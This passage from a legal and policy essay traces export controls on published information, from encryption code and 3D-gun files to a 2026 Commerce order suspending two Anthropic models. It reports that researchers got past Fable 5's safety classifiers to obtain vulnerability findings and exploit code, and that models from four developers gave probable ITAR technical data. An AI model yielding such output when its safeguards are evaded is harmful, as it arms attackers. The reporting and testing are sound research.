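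An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in July 2015 but did not decide whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The court found there was no longer a dispute to settle because the government had granted him one. To find out whether she needed a licence, a Dutch virologist with a similar paper would still have had to apply for one or risk prosecution.

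## Export control of published encryption code and gun files

Fouchier had not yet published his findings when the Dutch government told him to apply for a licence. The American government has also applied export rules to technical material already available in bookshops or on the internet. In the 1990s it tried to keep encryption programs from leaving the country, and since 2013 it has tried, with interruptions, to do the same with computer files for making guns.

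Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s, anyone with a home computer could run a strong cipher. The NSA had given up its secrecy orders on the cipher inventions of 1978, and no law stopped Americans from using encryption within the country. But the government could still limit exports, and it did so by including encryption software on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and radar.

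Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Source code is therefore both a text people can study and most of a working product, and the courts had to decide how much each mattered.

### The same cipher in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book was outside its control. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials said he needed a licence because the diskette was a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost, and sued.

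According to Karn's *Amended Complaint*, the code filled pages 456 to 570 of the book, and file servers outside the United States already offered working copies of several of the ciphers. The government answered that a ready-made product was a much greater threat than some code on the internet. It also argued that the public-domain exclusion covered only technical data, which did not include encryption software.

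The distinction made some practical difference. A foreigner with the book had to type or scan about 115 pages without a mistake, and one wrong digit in a cipher's tables can produce a program that runs but can't decrypt anyone else's messages. Karn conceded that using the book took more time and effort. But only one person had to do this work, because everyone else could copy the result. In 1997 the supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the errors.

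In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the source code on the diskette, then applied a test from a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under that test, a restriction that isn't aimed at the ideas expressed is valid if it is within the government's power, serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey found that officials were concerned with what the diskette could do, not with any opinion it expressed.

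Karn's best argument was that the control served no purpose because foreigners already had the ciphers. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it. He added that without the control, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that one more product would have mattered to them. If judges always defer in this way, no court will strike down a control on public information for being useless.

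Richey's ruling did not last long as a precedent. While Karn was appealing, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 for reconsideration under the new rules, without deciding whether Richey was right about free speech.

### Bernstein and Junger

The Commerce Department kept the distinction between paper and disk, exempting printed encryption code but requiring a licence to export most of the same code in electronic form. Its rules also counted posting code on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to prevent foreigners from accessing it. Unlike encryption, other technology under the EAR was generally not controlled once it was public.

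Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post online an encryption program called Snuffle that he had written as a student in Berkeley. In May 1999 he won his challenge to the export licensing rules in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked proper procedural safeguards. She said that a licensing system for speech must require officials to decide within a short, fixed time and allow a quick appeal in which the censor has to justify the restriction. She also compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

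Another judge on the panel dissented because he regarded encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics sometimes showed it to each other. In September, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. Lawyers still cite Fletcher's opinion for its reasoning, but it has no force as a precedent.

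Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and officials said four were controlled. They also told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the most durable of the three rulings. Judge Boyce Martin, who wrote the opinion and later upheld Roth's conviction, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, even though it also makes computers do things.

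Martin wrote that national security could outweigh free speech, but that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will directly reduce them. Under this test, unlike Richey's approach, the government has to explain what a control achieves when foreigners already have the code. Martin did not hold that the export rules were unconstitutional. He sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed after the appeal was argued, so he never applied the test. *Junger* still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

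### What the government freed in 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the new rules on January 14 in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The law firm Reed Smith (2000) told its clients that anyone could export publicly available source code without a licence or a government review, as long as users did not have to pay a fee or royalty for it. The exporter only had to send the government a written notice with the web address or a copy of the code. Many commercial products still needed a review, but after that they no longer needed a licence for each export.

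The government had stopped requiring permission to export public source code and instead required notice of where the code was. Such notice can't keep a foreign government from getting the code, but it does help American intelligence agencies find it.

After the change, a programmer could post source code freely, but the EAR still covered the object code that anyone could make from it with a compiler. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed most such object code from the regulations. The bureau reasoned that any user could download public software without restriction anyway, as quoted in Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*. Karn had made much the same point about his diskette 17 years earlier.

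Public encryption code still falls outside the EAR only if it meets separate conditions. Since March 2021, the notice requirement has applied only to source code for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means ciphers that are neither published nor approved by a standards body. Commercial encryption products can still need a review, and the usual sanctions on particular countries and buyers still apply.

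### Why the government gave way

Four explanations are commonly given for why the United States loosened its export controls on encryption: foreigners already had strong encryption, American companies were losing business, the government was losing in court, and nobody could stop people from copying code. All four probably contributed, but they explain different parts of the change.

Foreign availability can't explain the timing by itself. Karn had pointed out in the mid-1990s that the ciphers were available on foreign servers, and officials knew this when they refused him. The 1996 order that moved encryption to the Commerce Department stated that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. Officials were relying on the difference between a cipher an expert could find and one that came with ordinary software.

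In the mid-1990s Netscape, the leading maker of web browsers, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners an export version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student used computers at his institute to try enough of them to break a message from the export version in eight days. Foreigners who knew about the problem could install stronger encryption, but most people used what came with the browser.

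The same difference made the rules expensive for American companies. A foreign bank had little reason to buy software that a student could break when a European company could sell it stronger software. By the late 1990s shops were beginning to take credit card numbers over the internet, so weak encryption was a problem for a growing number of businesses. Commercial pressure best explains why the government relaxed the rules for companies' products, since Bernstein and Junger were suing only about their own code.

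Litigation best explains the special treatment of public source code. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after Fletcher's opinion. The rule gave more freedom to people who published code for free, like the professors who had sued, than to companies that sold it. It also ended the rehearing in *Bernstein* before the judges could set a permanent precedent. *Junger* can't have caused the change, because Martin issued his opinion in April 2000, three months after the rule came out.

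Officials had tolerated the copying of code for years, although it made the old policy harder to defend. The copying seems to have mattered more in 2011, when officials were clearing up the remaining controls and had little left to protect.

### Gun files and the State Department

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, designs guns that people can make at home. In May 2013 it posted files for 3D printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Within days the State Department told the company to remove the files while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them.

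The company complied, but people had reportedly downloaded the files about 100,000 times by then, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The department held that posting technical data where foreigners can reach it is an export. Officials took about two years to decide which files this applied to, and the company sued in 2015.

In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one to let the company post its files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that files posted now would stay online forever even if the company later lost, while waiting would cause only a delay if it later won. Warren had compared the risks in a similar way when he stopped *The Progressive*. The argument is weak for the Liberator, because copies were already online, but stronger for newer designs that the company had not yet released. The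 judges did not rule on the company's free speech claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

The government then reversed its position in a June 2018 settlement, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of the company's legal costs. The files went back online in late July. A group of states led by Washington sued at once, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the part of the settlement that allowed the company to post them. In November 2019 he ruled that the State Department had not properly justified its change of policy.

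Meanwhile, the government had been planning to move most non-military guns from the ITAR to the EAR, and it issued the rules in January 2020. The states went to court again and kept the gun files under the State Department for another year. The Ninth Circuit then ruled that judges couldn't review the decision to take the files off the Munitions List. The files moved to the Commerce Department on May 26, 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

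### Which files the Commerce Department still controls

Moving the files to the EAR would normally have ended export controls on them, because the EAR treat anything on an open website as published. The department had planned this in 2018 and received nearly 3,000 comments on its proposal for guns. Many people objected that anyone in the world would be able to download the files for a working gun. Fewer said that information about guns was so widely available that controlling it was impractical.

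The department then wrote an exception, which is now 15 CFR 734.7(c). Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a file remains subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions. It must be for producing a gun or its frame or receiver (the main part that holds the mechanism), someone must have posted it on the internet, and it must be ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

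The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) explains how narrow this is meant to be. The table shows how that explanation applies to an American who has instructions for making a pistol frame.

| What the American does | Effect under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Prints the instructions in a book or magazine | Published, so not controlled |
| Hands or posts a memory stick with the file to another American in the United States | Not an export |
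| Discusses the design on an open website | Published, so not controlled |
| Puts a machine-ready file on an open website | Still controlled |
| Gives the machine-ready file to a foreign visitor in the United States | A deemed export, which may need a licence |

This resembles the distinction between Karn's book and his diskette. The bureau did not control print, but it controlled the electronic version because a machine could use it directly. It conceded that 3D-printed guns had no significant military usefulness, but argued that unrestricted files could help smugglers and dangerous groups abroad and would undercut American efforts to help other countries control guns.

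The words "ready for insertion" are hard to apply. Engineers usually design a part in a computer-aided design (CAD) file, then use other software to turn it into instructions for a particular machine, a conversion that is sometimes almost automatic. The regulation doesn't specify how much conversion a file can need and still count as ready. A publisher could therefore post a design one step short of machine instructions and argue that the rule doesn't apply. If officials accept this, the rule adds very little effort for the person downloading the file, and if they don't, it covers much more than its wording suggests.

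### New Jersey and the question of code as speech

Export law mostly doesn't restrict what Americans give each other within the United States, but some state laws do. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions for printing a gun unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law.

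The plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that it doesn't cover code that only performs a function and has no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, a court must look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys, if anything.

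Krause rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, whereas some code only makes a machine carry out a task. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, but the robbery still isn't protected speech. The example is less convincing when applied to gun files, because a bank loses money as soon as someone robs it, while a person who downloads a gun file still has to decide to print it and may only want to study the design.

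Krause dismissed the case because the complaint didn't explain what the various files did or which of them the New Jersey law covered. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, and the state hadn't banned those. The trial court had offered the company a chance to add the missing details, but the company refused. Krause did not decide whether these particular files were speech. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling more broadly, as confirming that states may restrict such files.

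Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as somewhat helpful to technology companies, because another appeals court has now accepted that code can be protected speech. But a company has to prove that its own code is expressive. A Richmond law journal's *Is Code Protected Speech?* calls the decision "a new test and a new obstacle".

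The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and the company has asked the Supreme Court to take it. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates ideas, and the code's function matters only when the government defends the restriction. Under Krause's approach, a publisher has to show that the code is expressive before the government has to defend anything. The justices asked New Jersey for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, U.S. Supreme Court docket, 2026). As of early December, the justices had not announced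 whether they would hear the case.

The disagreement matters most for files that are already in circulation. Only a publisher who gets past the first stage can demand evidence that the restriction reduces some harm, and point to the existing copies. The disagreement could also matter for AI, since Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

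In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld the law against distributing it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs. Many websites already had copies by the time of the ruling.

### Did the controls make a difference?

Both controls arguably failed because copies existed elsewhere. Karn's ciphers were on foreign servers before he applied to export them, and the Liberator remained on file-sharing sites after its designers took it down. Blackman and Flores state that "millions of downloads" followed the company's releases in 2012, 2013 and 2018. That figure covers all the company's material, including diagrams and legal information, and the company benefits from a large number because it makes restriction look futile. But even a small fraction of those downloads would be too many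 copies to recover.

American controls on gun files posted in the United States also do little to stop people from publishing designs in other countries. A German designer published one in Germany in 2020, and insurgents in Myanmar later made the weapon.

The other reading is that the controls delayed access and made it less convenient. The company's conduct offers some evidence for this. Although it was founded to spread these files, it kept them off its open website for most of 2013 to 2018, and after the states' lawsuit it sold them by mail on memory sticks and cards. According to the Third Circuit, when it returned to online distribution in 2020, it began screening visitors and refusing people outside the United States, whom the export rule was meant to exclude. It also refuses people in New Jersey who don't have a federal firearms licence, which shows the effect of the state's law.

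This evidence covers one publisher and doesn't show how easily a foreigner can get a gun file. The people the publisher turned away may have found the same file elsewhere in a few minutes. A good test would compare foreign downloads from all sources before and after the rule, but many copies are on sites that don't publish such figures. On the available evidence, 734.7(c) changed how the best-known American publisher distributes its files, but whether the rule changed much else is uncertain.

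Supporters can also argue that the threat of prosecution keeps the files off large websites, where a curious teenager looking for a printable toy might come across them. Thingiverse, a popular library of 3D designs, did remove gun parts in December 2012, and Facebook began blocking links to the files in August 2018. But Thingiverse acted five months before the State Department's letter and soon after a school shooting in Connecticut, which suggests that reputation mattered at least as much as export law. The law may have influenced Facebook more, since it acted while lawyers were fighting over the settlement.

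The case for delay is stronger for encryption. For several years the rules kept strong encryption out of the standard browser that non-experts abroad used, though they didn't keep ciphers from foreign experts. The weaker browser encryption helped the NSA if it wanted to read the messages of people who took no special care. It was much less useful against a foreign intelligence service, which could have someone type in 115 pages.

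The delay also caused harm after the rules ended. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" keys that American officials had required for foreigners in the 1990s, although nobody needed them anymore. In 2015 researchers demonstrated an attack, called FREAK, that put Americans at risk as well as foreigners. It could trick a browser and a website into using such a key, so that an eavesdropper could read the connection.

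## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The government first tried to bring AI models under export law in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, by controlling only their weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the most advanced models to the EAR's control list as item 4E091. Most of the rule dealt with the chips used to train such models.

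The new entry covered models whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about four months for this. An American company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to any other country, even an ally, because officials feared that someone there would steal them or pass them on. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

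The rule exempted open-weight models, since their weights are already published, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was a sensible way to handle semi-public knowledge, because the rule's scope would have narrowed automatically as open-weight models improved. But if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, the rule could have protected a lead of only about that length.

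Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule, which it never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So the entry for weights was apparently still in the regulations, unenforced, when the Commerce Department restricted two models by letter in June 2026.

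### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small group of approved organisations for defending computer systems.

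Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the findings (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). After about a day of hurried discussions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

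Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

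Lutnick wrote in a second letter on June 26 that talks had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. The exemption covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic describes its response as fixes and commitments, not as formal conditions. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with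 American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether other models offered the same help

The letter gave no details of the danger. The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, and that the result amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused.

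Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. On the night of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor, already known and discoverable by other public models. The company later tested this and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

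Karn made much the same objection about his diskette of ciphers, but the objection is stronger here because Anthropic tested the alternatives. An American order could not have switched off Kimi K2.7 in China. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials may have worried more about what someone else could obtain with the same method or a better one, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

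How much the shutdown achieved depends on how far the safeguards had failed. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and that nobody had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown kept very little from anyone. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and in late July Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

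The government's other dealings with Anthropic made the motives for the June order harder to judge. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. That could mean they were punishing Anthropic, or only that nobody had brought them a similar report about a competitor.

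### The powers that Commerce cited

The Commerce Department normally creates an export control by publishing a regulation. It can act faster with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere.

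The letter relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

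Mayer Brown accepts that a model with these abilities could interest Chinese or Russian intelligence services. Even so, a power to stop those services does not obviously justify cutting off an ordinary Canadian user. The government could argue that a spy can open an account from Canada as easily as from China, which is similar to the reason for the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence. But the spy could also use an American's account, and the letter left Americans free to use the models.

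### Whether using a model is an export

Both powers apply only if the company has exported something. When a customer uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of the model under the EAR, because a release has to reveal the technology itself and the customer never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

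The bureau had also taken this view of other online software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of a program as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Cloud-computing companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website at the end of June. An agency can change its interpretation of a regulation, but the letter did so for a single company without explaining why the earlier opinions were wrong.

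A bill in Congress also suggests that Commerce lacked this power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought new authority was necessary. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

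Commerce might have had a better argument based on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, selling answers resembles exporting the model. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, from which engineers can reconstruct something like the source code. Yet the EAR don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

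The comparison is good legally, although copying a model by distillation may be more practical than recovering a program by reverse engineering. Even so, the distillation argument supports restricting customers who send questions in bulk, but doesn't explain why a single question from a foreign user should need a licence.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order "plausible", meaning that export law offered a framework in which such an order could make sense. He was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions it cited. He thought the framework fitted model weights best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers, and might remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He also thought that some dangerous answers might count as technology. But he largely agreed with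 the Harvard essay on the question that mattered most to users, finding it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. Fable 5 was widely available to use, but its weights were not published, because Anthropic had never let the public copy them.

In November, the bureau restricted one kind of remote access without deciding whether access itself is an export. The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also required licences for foreign data centres that use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The restriction applies to the chips, which were physically exported. Remote access to a model running on servers in the United States involves no such physical export.

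### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in Washington, asking a federal judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the shutdown threatened its survival.

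Legion mainly argued that no statute authorised the order. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the president's emergency economic powers do not let him restrict. The letter cited export law, so this second argument would have mattered only if the government had turned to those powers.

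Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge decided that question or whether access is an export. The government had similarly lifted the Damnjanovics' secrecy orders before trial and changed the encryption rules before the rehearing in *Bernstein*. Here, the negotiations with Anthropic probably explain the timing better than the week-old lawsuit does.

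### Comparison with a secrecy order

The June letter resembled a secrecy order in that officials acted against private work without a hearing and wrote directly to the people concerned.

| | Secrecy order | Letter of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Binds the applicant at once | Bound Anthropic at once |
| Reasons | The applicant may never learn why the agency objected | Cited two legal powers but gave no details of the danger |
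| Duration | One year, renewable indefinitely | Lifted after 18 days |
| Review | A petition to lift the order, then an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | A licence application to Commerce, or a lawsuit |
| Compensation | Available by law but hard to win | None under export law |

Export orders are hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, which may be why Legion concentrated on the limits of the statutes.

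Export law gave Anthropic and Legion no right to claim compensation, even though they could have estimated their losses fairly well. They had the customers, contracts and sales records that inventors under secrecy orders usually lack.

Anthropic also had an advantage over inventors under secrecy orders. Its users already knew what the product did, so it could tell the public about the export order within hours and argue that the danger was exaggerated. An inventor may have to reveal the details that a secrecy order protects in order to explain why her device is harmless.

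The order was also unusually effective at withdrawing something already released. Defense Distributed's gun files kept circulating after the State Department's letter, but when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after three days, users had their saved answers but no copy of the model. If Anthropic had posted the weights on June 9, a letter on June 12 would have been too late to withdraw them.

### Release to vetted users

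After June 26, Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The approval worked much like an export licence, which lets a named recipient have something that others may not. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to partners it chose, so the practical change was that officials now had a say.

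The approved partners' foreign employees could use the model too. Officials had evidently decided that a foreign engineer at a trusted power company was an acceptable risk, which is hard to reconcile with a rule based on nationality. A rule based on the user's employer and purpose would make more sense.

Another AI developer soon adopted the same arrangement without an order. Mayer Brown reports that the company announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release. In an executive order of June 2, the president had promised voluntary cooperation and disclaimed mandatory licensing. But the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's model, and it might not have felt entirely free to refuse.

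Limited release benefits computer security. Attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, so giving defenders access first lets them make repairs before attackers have an equally good tool. But people who are not on the list, such as independent researchers and small companies, may have good uses for the model and no obvious way to qualify when nobody has published the criteria.

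Rasser proposes a statutory agency to make such decisions. It would normally have 30 days to review a powerful model before release. In an emergency, it would check a reported weakness within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary restriction, which would lapse unless the agency issued written findings within 30 days. A minor weakness might require only a repair and closer monitoring. Under such a system, officials who agreed that the problem was narrow could have asked Anthropic to block Amazon's technique while Fable 5 stayed online.

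Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set by law. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within the existing rules. Once officials identify the technical abilities that worry them, they could put those abilities in a temporary category on the export control list, so that every developer would know the threshold.

### Model weights as speech

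Requiring a licence to publish model weights raises a free-speech problem that may not arise when the licence is for using a hosted model. Vagle argued in October 2026 that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides of that question. In *Junger*, Judge Martin protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and nobody wrote them line by line, so they look more like object code. But researchers publish weights for colleagues to study, and a model can produce text on almost any subject. Under Judge Krause's approach in the New Jersey gun-file case, a publisher would have to show that particular weights had an expressive purpose or use. A research group releasing a model with a paper about how it works might show this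 more easily than a company releasing one as a product.

Vagle's approach would let Congress act without waiting for courts to settle the matter. The safeguards Judge Fletcher listed in *Bernstein*, such as a fixed deadline for officials, are a possible model. They would have improved the June order even if the First Amendment did not apply to it.

Deadlines for officials are harder to apply to open weights, because a company can withdraw a hosted model released after a missed deadline but can't recall weights it has published. The Fifth Circuit gave a similar reason for keeping Defense Distributed's files offline while its case continued. But a government that may delay publication whenever release is irreversible could delay every open model indefinitely. A fair compromise might be to allow one short extension, if a judge approves it after seeing evidence that the model poses a danger that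 public models don't already pose.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement No. 48, to add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. Officials said most AI technology would remain free to export. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies at once, before the final version took effect, according to the commerce ministry's answers to questions in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

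The ministry answered the question the American letter had left open. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote a spokesperson who said the test for an export was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Setting up a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection through which their own software sends it questions) is not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported that API access is excluded.

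This is close to the Harvard essay's distinction between the model and its answers. It also suits Chinese companies, which could keep selling AI services abroad without applying for a licence for each customer. The line is not perfectly consistent, because the ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, even though some weights must then leave the country.

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company would still need a licence to release restricted technology as open source, but officials would grant it automatically, almost as soon as the company applied. This resembles the notice requirement in the American encryption rule of 2000. Because the government would receive notice before the weights were public, it could later start refusing licences without creating a new system.

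The spokesperson said the exclusion for apps and APIs applies to models in the restricted category. It is less clear whether a Chinese company could let foreigners use a hosted model to generate malicious code, since the draft prohibits exporting that technology altogether.

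## AI answers that contain export-controlled or classified information

The June order restricted two whole models, regardless of what users asked them. Export rules may also apply to a single answer, even without a letter from the Commerce Department. If a chatbot gives a foreign user correct and detailed instructions for making part of a missile, the answer could be technical data under the ITAR, just as it could if an engineer had emailed it.

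### Plain questions to four companies' models

The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, tested whether AI models already give out export-controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had analysed for the State Department whether particular products fell under the arms-export rules. The institute and the expert asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of equipment on the Munitions List. The institute reported in Just Security that every model gave information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

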